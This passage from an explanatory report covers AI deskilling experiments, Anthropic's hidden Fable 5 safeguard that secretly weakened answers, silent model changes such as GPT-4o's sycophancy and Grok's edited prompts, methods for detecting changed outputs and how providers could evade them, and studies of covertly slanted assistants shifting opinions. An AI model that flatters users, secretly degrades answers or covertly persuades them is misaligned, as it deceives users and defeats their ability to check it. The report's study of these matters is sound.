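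If a provider withdrew its service, reduced effort might matter little, because a dispatcher with a caller on the line can't press "skip" and has strong reasons to try. Reduced learning would matter a great deal to anyone who had trained with AI or used it on a project they now had to finish alone. Lost skill would matter most for experienced staff, who are usually the fallback for everyone else. The invented worker whose unaided output fell from 100 units a day to 80 had lost skill.

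None of the experiments described here properly tests for lost skill. That would require randomly giving AI to people who are already good at a job, letting them use it for months, and then taking it away. The field evidence is also thin. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes it as one contested observational study of the Polish endoscopists, a parallel from aviation, and some small or correlational findings.

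### Learning something new with AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on whether using AI reduces learning, with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023 and took up four 90-minute maths sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group of students practised with an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4. A second group used GPT Tutor, a version instructed to give hints but not the answer, and a third had no AI.

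According to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than the group without AI, then scored 17% worse on a test they took alone. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as those without AI. The tutor version therefore removed most of the harm, but its users' much better practice results did not lead to better test scores. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the study's paper, Bastani and colleagues suggest that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch".

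A manager can't judge how staff would cope without AI from the work they do with it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that AI users solved puzzles faster with help than they later did alone.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied learning on the job by asking 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 50% and the others about 65%, and the AI group had not been significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, supported the research, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain the result.

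The gap was widest on questions about finding mistakes in code. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and probably learned from fixing them. Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it, with average scores ranging from 24% to 86%. Those who asked for explanations did best, but the 86% is the average of only two people, and the largest group had seven.

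In one of Shen and Tamkin's early trials, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after firmer warnings. The same problem could affect any online experiment. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues mainly relied on asking people not to cheat. They also marked decimal answers as wrong to discourage calculator use, but that wouldn't stop someone from asking a chatbot for a fraction. Hidden AI use could have made the gaps between their groups look larger or smaller, depending on which group did more of it.

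In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some used a coding agent that edited their code directly. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users produced better games in less time but understood their own code much less well.

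Balepur and colleagues then took the agent away and asked everyone to add features, with only the chatbot to help. The former agent users did about as well as the others, because they had better code to build on, which made up for understanding it less. Among people whose first version was equally good, those who had used the agent tended to do worse. A company that loses its coding agent would keep the code the agent had written, so it might manage small changes quite well. It could have more trouble if something broke that nobody on the staff understood, but the students' game was too simple to test that.

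### Experiments that found little or no harm

In August 2026, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues ran a similar fractions experiment with 704 adults in the United Kingdom (*Designing Against Deskilling*, 2026). People who had practised with AI solved 62% of the final problems, and those who had practised without it solved 65%. The difference was not statistically significant.

Maier and colleagues' result doesn't contradict that of Liu and colleagues. Maier and colleagues split their participants into five groups, so their main comparison included only 283 people. They designed the study to detect an effect of at least 0.3 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary), but Liu and colleagues found an effect of only 0.2 in the better of their fractions experiments. Maier and colleagues' result is compatible with no harm, with some benefit, and with harm several times larger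 than the 3 points they observed.

Maier and colleagues' assistant may also have been less harmful because it gave guidance by default and a full answer only when someone explicitly asked, which fewer than 40% of the people in the main AI group ever did. They also told participants in advance that they would take a test without AI, which may have encouraged them to practise. People often get no such warning before an actual cutoff.

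Two of the other groups received written feedback after each problem on how much of the work they had handed over to the AI. They asked for fewer complete answers and did somewhat better on the final test, though the improvement was barely statistically significant. This is better evidence than Liu's that the way people use AI matters, because participants were randomly assigned to receive the feedback.

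*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a review, describes a trial in which 572 University of Nottingham students studied Esperanto. They had a 15-minute lesson and about 20 minutes of practice in a supervised room, then took an exam alone, with a reward for doing well. Students with unrestricted ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions than those without it, but their exam scores were practically the same (0.04 standard deviations higher). Perhaps the reward made everyone try hard in the exam. That would fit the idea that Liu's participants were partly just making less effort, but learning Esperanto words is also quite different from doing fractions.

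Some trials in the same review found a benefit. In one small trial, 70 dental students in Cyprus took a surprise exam, and those who had used ChatGPT for an assignment scored about half a standard deviation higher than those who had searched the literature in the usual way.

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to office work. It gave 1,174 adults in Argentina an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, along with several sources of information, and paid them according to how well they replied. AI improved the replies considerably. Participants then answered more questions without it. Less-educated participants who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not, and more-educated participants scored about the same either way. But these questions concerned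 the problem they had just worked on, not a new one, so some people may have remembered the assistant's diagnosis.

Studies in university courses provide evidence over longer periods. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), researchers randomly gave 75 of 153 students in a mathematical proofs course early access to an AI support system. These students scored 2.6 points higher than the others on two homework assignments. On the next exam, which students took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Beyond Access* (2026) found that students who had unrestricted AI during a statistics course and students who had none got almost identical average exam scores, though with a lot of uncertainty.

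These results make it hard to say whether AI usually makes people worse at working alone. The harm seems most likely when an assistant readily gives complete answers to someone who is supposed to be learning. The evidence is stronger that people lose most of the improvement they get from AI when they lose access to it, which alone would make a sudden cutoff disruptive.

### How quickly people recover

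Recovery time could matter as much as the size of the initial drop. Suppose the staff of the invented dispatch desk can handle 80 units a day without AI and need to handle 90. A 19-day withdrawal like that of Fable 5 would leave them short for two days if they get back to 90 after two days of practice, but for all 19 days if they need two months.

The experiments provide almost no data on whether people recover after losing the AI. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing it, on three problems, and say they don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) is one of the few studies with a delayed test. Students who had written a program with AI scored 41% on a quiz about it, compared with 53% for students who had worked without AI. The gap was the same 48 hours later. By then, 12 of the 29 AI users couldn't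 recall a single line of their own code, compared with 1 of the 26 others. But the delayed test measures how long students remember their programs. To measure recovery, the researchers would have had to let them practise between the two tests.

The effect might also grow with repeated use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people answered new questions immediately after using AI, and their accuracy declined over several weeks. The study had no group without AI, so boredom or harder questions could also explain the decline.

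Without data, the cause of the drop gives some clue to how long it might last. If people are making less effort, the drop could end as soon as they realise that the AI isn't coming back that day. If they never learned the skill, learning it will probably take about as long as it would have originally. If they have lost the skill, recovery should take somewhere in between, because relearning is usually faster than learning. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which concerns medical training, argues that deskilling is in principle the most straightforward of these problems to treat, since a doctor can go back to practising. But a hospital might not be able to arrange that practice during an emergency.

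People may also fail to notice that they need practice. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had played a game with AI help had no reliable advantage once they played alone, yet they rated their unaided performance as more successful than people who had never had help rated theirs. Maier and colleagues note that the students in Bastani's study didn't recognise the harm to their performance either, but found no such difference in self-knowledge among their own participants.

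### "Nobody needs to do this without AI"

A critic could compare these tests to examining an accountant without a calculator. If AI is nearly always available, what matters is how well people work with it, and participants given AI usually did better while they had it. The objection is strong for fractions, since anyone who loses access to a chatbot still has the calculator on their phone.

Liu and colleagues reply that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra. That is a good reason to worry about pupils like those in Bastani's study, but Liu's participants were adults, and nobody tested whether they got worse at anything more advanced.

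Another reply is that people need some skill to use AI well. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Hamsa Bastani worried that people who lean on these tools will not build the fundamental skills they need to use them effectively. Shen and Tamkin point out that a programmer who can't find mistakes can't check code written by AI. This reply applies even if access never fails, but it will become weaker if models make fewer mistakes, and both experiments used models that are now well out of date.

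A cutoff would do more harm if the model were better, because people would lose more. A test without the AI is the right one for any job that can't wait and has no other fallback, such as emergency dispatch.

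## Changes to outputs that users were not told about

The participants in those experiments could see that their assistant was gone, but users may not notice when an assistant's answers get worse. In June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it would deliberately weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling the people who received them. The company dropped the secrecy within two days.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

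When Fable 5 launched, its classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model by training on its answers) openly switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8. In the model's 319-page system card, a technical document about its abilities and risks, Anthropic described another safeguard that gave users no notice. It applied to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips.

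*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage, which names three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives, for instance by adding an instruction the user can't see. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal calculations to change its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights to change how the model behaves without retraining all of it. Whichever method Anthropic used, Fable 5 would still answer, but less usefully. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

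Limiting one ability without disturbing others seems difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. Anthropic says the version it launched did not increase those signs of distress.

Anthropic didn't mention the hidden safeguard in the launch announcement. It listed the three visible classifiers and promised to tell users whenever one of them sent a request to Opus 4.8. A customer who read the announcement but not the system card would reasonably have concluded that every new restriction was visible.

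Criticism began within hours. On June 10, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Anthropic revised the system card on June 11, and requests that trigger this safeguard now go to an Opus model with a notice, as with the other safeguards. The visible version had been in place for a day or two at most when the export-control order made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone.

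### What the press got wrong

Press accounts disagree about what the hidden safeguard covered. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Anthropic had been secretly altering answers to suspected distillation requests. The original system card rules this out, because it contrasts the hidden safeguard with those for "cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation attempts", which users could see. The launch announcement also lists distillation among the visible categories.

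The system card no longer contains that sentence, because Anthropic rewrote the section on June 11 and noted the change in a list of corrections. But there is little doubt about the original wording, because Willison's copy matches the one in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, which the AI researcher Nathan Lambert published on Interconnects on launch day.

Two other reports contain different mistakes. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Fable 5 had been quietly switching to a less capable model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* repeated this and added that the model's documentation did not disclose the restriction. The original passage disclosed the restriction and stated that Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model".

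Few ordinary customers had reason to worry about being suspected of distillation, because it usually involves huge numbers of requests. But an engineer could set off the hidden safeguard with an ordinary-looking question about spreading a training job over many computers.

### Why Anthropic hid it and why researchers objected

Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting the model and for hiding the limit. It limited the model because it feared speeding up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a ban does little to stop people willing to break it. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Anthropic also wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips.

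Anthropic hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard, according to a statement that Willison (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Someone who sees a notice can reword the request until the notice disappears, and so learn what the classifier misses. A classifier that withstands this probing also has to block many harmless requests, and making it robust takes time. Probing is much harder without a notice, so Anthropic could use a narrower classifier that caught few harmless requests and could release the model sooner.

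This advantage should apply at least as strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, yet Anthropic accepted visible safeguards and many false alarms there. Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to correct. A biologist who sees a notice can complain that the question was harmless, but an engineer who receives a secretly weakened answer doesn't know there is anything to report. Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% would therefore have been hard for outsiders to check.

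Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. Lambert accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible safeguards, however frustrating, but could no longer trust Fable 5 for work on building models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that hidden limits "could silently damage all sorts of work", including some of Ball's own. A researcher measuring Fable 5's abilities might also have mistaken the hidden safeguard for a weakness in the model.

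Others objected to the limit itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that if Anthropic uses its best model for frontier research and hinders everyone else, the frontier still advances and power becomes more concentrated. Making the safeguard visible doesn't address his objection. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the trust Anthropic had broken.

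The critics quoted in these reports were responding to Anthropic's description of the policy in its system card, and none of them gave a confirmed example of an altered answer. Without that description, they might never have known about the policy.

### The cost of visible safeguards

Visible safeguards also make a model less useful. Anthropic ran Fable 5 five times on each of the 89 coding tasks in Terminal-Bench. In 20.9% of the attempts, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 completed the task. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards probably account for most of the 3.7-point gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That gap is about 70% of Mythos 5's 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8.

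Fewer than 5% of all sessions in Fable 5's early use involved a switch to Opus. The figure was much higher on Terminal-Bench, so switching can heavily affect one kind of work even when the overall average is low.

Fable 5 became more restrictive when it returned on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new cybersecurity classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic disclosed that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A programmer who asked for the same help on June 10 and July 2 might have received an answer from Fable 5 the first time and from Opus 4.8 the second.

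That programmer would have received somewhat worse output but would have known it, and could have rephrased the request or tried a rival model. A provider can also reduce such losses later, as Anthropic did when it retrained the biology classifier in August. When it announced that update, Anthropic invited users to keep sending feedback, which they can do because the notices tell them when they are affected.

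### Training errors, faulty infrastructure and edited instructions

The hidden safeguard was deliberate. Most of the other well-documented silent changes were accidents, or edits that the company later disowned.

| Product | Cause | When | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A training error | April 2025 | Flattery and excessive agreement |
| Claude | Three infrastructure faults | August and September 2025 | Worse answers, varying from user to user |
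| Grok | Edited instructions | February, May and July 2025 | Political bias, off-topic remarks, then praise for Hitler |
| Claude Code | A changed setting, a bug and an edited instruction | March and April 2026 | Forgetfulness, repetition and worse code |

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. In an explanation quoted by Futurism, OpenAI said the changes weakened the main scoring signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that something was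 slightly off, but OpenAI released the update on April 25 and began to reverse it three days later.

OpenAI did not announce the update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. Willison notes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch. A model may therefore behave differently from one month to the next under the same name.

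In 2025, three overlapping faults occurred in the systems that run Claude (InfoQ, 2025). The first sent requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests to the model Sonnet 4. The second corrupted some answers, so a person writing in English might see a few Thai or Chinese characters in the reply. The third was in the software that translates programs for Google's chips, and it affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

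Users began complaining in early August. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, these complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic reported on September 12, in the incident log *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put fixes in place. Some users therefore received worse answers for about a month before the company could explain why.

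Grok's changes came from its system prompt. In February 2025, people who asked Grok for its hidden instructions found one telling it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An executive at xAI, the Musk-owned company behind Grok, said an employee had made the edit without approval. On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts, which xAI attributed to a code update that had left outdated instructions active for 16 hours.

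Users noticed the May and July changes almost at once because the results were so strange. The subtler February instruction affected only some answers about two people, and the clearest evidence of it came from the prompt itself. A change like that could influence what people believe without producing any answer that looks broken.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse in spring 2026 because of three separate changes, none of them a training error. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that on March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. It told users about this in the product, but most kept the new default. On March 26, it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short,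 which made the code worse.

Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems. Several weeks of testing the new instruction showed no decline, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic removed the instruction after four days. It published its explanation on April 23, about seven weeks after it started looking into the complaints. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses and had cancelled their subscriptions.

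In the same explanation, Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. Less than seven weeks later, it released Fable 5 with a safeguard designed to degrade the model for certain requests. The statement may well have been true in April, but customers could not have relied on it still being true in June.

These cases are not a fair sample of silent changes, because they became known when users complained loudly, extracted a prompt, or read about the change in a company document. A small change that nobody noticed and no company disclosed would not appear in the table.

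### Fixed test questions

The simplest way to detect a change is to ask a model the same questions at intervals and compare the scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made this approach famous by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. In the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers took this as proof that OpenAI had made the model less intelligent.

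The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2023) replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime. A model that had switched from usually answering "prime" to usually answering "not prime" would show the same drop without losing any ability. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of non-primes, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what a model would score by always giving the same answer.

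*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* reported that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing dropped from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The main reason was that the June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the programs fail the test. The code itself was not necessarily worse.

The criticism is right that the model was as capable as before, but changed behaviour can still cause harm. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code automatically would have found in June that most of it failed. The models tested are now long out of date, but the results remain useful as a lesson in designing tests.

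Small changes also take large tests to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and a new instruction lowers this to 77%. A tester needs about 2,900 questions before the change and another 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same questions both times can reduce the number. A customer who tries twenty prompts every week would almost certainly miss a drop this small, though they would catch a severe failure.

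### Comparing two sets of outputs

Scores discard most of the information in an answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares the text of two sets of answers to test whether they could plausibly have come from the same model.

A tester can send the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then use a formula to measure how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. If the service runs the same model in the same way, its answers should resemble the copy's answers about as much as the copy's answers resemble one another. To see how large a gap between these similarities could arise by chance, the tester can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two new sets and measure the gap again. If the real gap is larger than nearly all the gaps from the random splits, the service and the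 copy probably differ.

Gao and colleagues tried altering models in ways such as compressing the weights to save memory. Their best tests had a median 77.4% chance of detecting these alterations, using an average of ten answers per prompt. They also checked 31 commercial services that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced outputs that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had published. A different setting or a software fault could have the same effect, so this doesn't show that the eleven were worse or that anyone meant to deceive.

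The method works best for open-weight models because the tester can run a trusted copy, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Claude. A tester can compare Claude's answers from January with its answers from February, but this can't reveal a restriction that was there from the start, as the one in Fable 5 was.

Newer methods for detecting these changes are cheaper and more sensitive. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some providers let customers see these probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) describes a method that requests a single token many times and tracks the average probabilities. It could detect a change as small as one step of additional training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

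Many providers don't reveal the probabilities their models assign to possible next tokens. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin and colleagues get around this by using prompts for which two next tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the model can alter how often each token appears, so the tester only has to count them. The researchers found such prompts easily for models that answer immediately. Models that reason at length before answering, as many leading ones now do, are harder to test this way.

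A provider could probably evade these tests if it wanted to. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examines providers that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Tests based only on text were less reliable when the provider made the substitution for only a fraction of requests. A provider that recognises test questions can also send them to the real model.

### Why a change to 0.03% of requests is so hard to find

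Suppose an auditor had sent Fable 5 a random sample of ordinary customers' requests while the hidden safeguard was active. If the safeguard altered 0.03% of them, the chance that a sample of n requests included at least one altered answer would be

1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ.

A sample of 1,000 requests has about a 26% chance of including at least one altered answer. The chance reaches 95% at roughly 10,000 requests, which would include three altered answers on average.

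The auditor would still have to recognise the affected requests. If the model normally gets 80% of questions right and the safeguard lowers this to 40% for the requests it affects, the average over all requests would fall by 0.012 percentage points. The auditor would need about 170 million requests with the safeguard and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop from scores alone.

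The effect on the targeted organisations could be far larger. If all the altered requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and each of these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would alter 30% of their requests. Each would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one altered answer within nine requests. If each sent ten times the average, the safeguard would alter 3% of their requests, and it would take about 100 requests to reach the same chance.

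An auditor who knew what to look for would therefore do much better by asking about training language models. If the safeguard altered half of those answers, accuracy on them would fall from 80% to 60%, and the auditor could probably detect the drop by asking about 80 questions with the safeguard and 80 without it. An auditor who asked only about law, medicine and history might send a million requests and never see an altered answer. The sensitive methods of Chauvin and colleagues would also miss the safeguard if their test prompts were on unrelated subjects, because it would leave those answers unchanged.

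Fable 5 had no earlier version without the safeguard, so even a well-informed auditor would have needed something else to compare it with. The auditor could have written each programming task twice, once as part of training a language model and once as part of, say, a weather simulation. If the first version consistently received worse answers, a hidden restriction would be a plausible explanation. But a classifier that recognised the underlying task might flag both versions, in which case the comparison could miss the restriction.

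Cai and colleagues consider a more direct check, in which secure hardware certifies which model and software produced an answer. The provider would have to agree to this. Someone outside the company would also need to inspect the certified software to rule out a hidden restriction, because software that weakens answers on certain subjects could be certified too.

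## Experiments on whether a slanted assistant changes what people think

The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 made some answers less useful. A provider could use similar methods to make answers favor a policy, a product or a candidate. Researchers have studied the possible effects by building slanted assistants and giving them to people without mentioning the slant.

### Writing assistants with a hidden opinion

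In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested ways to finish their sentences. It had a hidden instruction to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Participants could accept or ignore its suggestions.

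People who wrote with an assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue for it as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On the survey's full scale, the favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those whose assistant agreed with them found its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose assistant disagreed.

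GPT-3 is long out of date, and Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people have firm views. Members of the same team, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two experiments with a total of 2,582 people that included more contested questions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments.

In the first experiment, people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing and moved less, so the arguments alone don't explain the effect. About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggested words, and their views shifted too.

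In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a slanted assistant again moved towards its side, while the control group's didn't change. Roughly three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

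The researchers measured opinions soon after the writing task, so they don't know whether the shift lasts. They also don't know why it happens, though people may adjust their opinion to fit what they have just written.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

A chatbot can also argue with its user directly. The largest study of this, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Researchers instructed the models to argue for a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and, averaged across versions of the test, moved people's agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale.

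Facts and evidence worked best. Models told to supply them moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and storytelling were less effective. Giving the model personal details about the user added less than half a point, and using ten times more computing power in the model's original training added about 1.6 points.

Later training, which shapes how a finished model behaves, could matter more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version did, so a routine update can make a product more persuasive even if no one intends it.

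Fact-checking also rated the newer version's claims as accurate less often, by about 13 percentage points. When the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across the whole study, 81% of claims were accurate, but for the most persuasive combinations of model and instructions, nearly 30% were inaccurate.

Persuasion depended on how many claims a model made, and making them false doesn't seem to have helped. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it produced more falsehoods but didn't change more minds. A provider could therefore probably slant an assistant using only true facts, and checking its statements one by one would not reveal the slant.

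Some of the effect lasted. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original shift.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

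People also act on what chatbots tell them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI persuasion raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But the effects on attitudes did not correlate with the effects on behaviour, so a change in survey answers is a poor guide to what people will do.

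### Hiding the slant weakens it

The models in those three studies argued openly. A provider that wanted to avoid notice would have to hold back. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how much less persuasive that makes a model. They secretly marked a fifth of the books in a large catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book from it.

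| How the assistant promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Persuaded people to choose them | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Persuaded people while hiding the intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

When a chatbot only listed the sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions, 26.8% of people chose one. Compared with that baseline, hiding the persuasion removed more than half of its effect, but it still changed the choice of about one person in seven. The stakes were low, since most participants later preferred a dollar to the book they had picked.

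### Eight weeks with a covertly slanted chatbot

All these experiments made people spend time on a subject the researchers had picked, but most everyday conversations with a chatbot never mention a given political issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest test so far of what a provider could do with a hidden instruction.

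The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use it. After four weeks, they secretly changed the system prompt for 1,422 of these people, instructing the model to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income (regular cash payments to everyone). The model was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally.

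After eight weeks, these people's views had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This only just passed the researchers' planned significance test, and none of the seven weekly surveys showed a significant effect. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The conversation moved their views by 0.49 points, about as much as the slanted autocomplete moved people's views in Williams-Ceci's first experiment.

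Part of the reason is that the argument seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people with the slanted version never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But even people who received the argument moved by only about 0.068 standard deviations, so a passing remark also seems much weaker than a discussion.

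A side experiment on the same platform supports this. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was either balanced or slanted in favour of social media. The slanted version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 standard deviations remained three weeks later.

Forced exposure is therefore a strong objection to the earlier studies, at least as a guide to politics. They show what happens once a persuasive conversation starts, but people rarely start one on their own. In one week of September 2026, users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The objection is weaker for questions that users bring to the assistant themselves, such as which pension to choose, because they will read the slanted answer every time they ask.

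### Why a shared slant does not average out

A small effect can still matter if it pushes a great many people the same way. Suppose 20 million voters use one provider's assistant, and half of them don't support a proposal in a coming referendum. The provider adds a hidden instruction to argue for it. When Velez and colleagues treated one of their questions as a yes-or-no vote, the covert slant won over about 1% of people. Applied to this example, that is

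10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000 people,

which raises support among the users from 50% to 50.5%.

Now suppose the same voters get their advice from 10,000 people with 2,000 clients each. Every adviser is just as biased as the assistant and wins over 1% of the 1,000 clients who disagree, or 10 people. But each adviser's bias is independent of the others' and equally likely to point either way. Most of the changes then cancel out, leaving a typical net shift of

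10 × √10,000 = 1,000 people.

Each client is influenced just as much in both cases, but the effect on the vote is a hundred times smaller with thousands of advisers. Having a few rival AI providers reduces the effect much less. If five providers had equal shares of the users and leaned independently of one another, the typical net shift would still be about 45,000 people.

The 1% figure in the example is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 1.6% shift away from the intended view to a 3.7% shift towards it, or from 160,000 people lost to 370,000 gained. Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week and steered them towards economics, so ordinary users would probably meet the argument less often. They expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. The example also assumes that people vote as they answer surveys, and that nobody discovers the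 instruction and campaigns against it.

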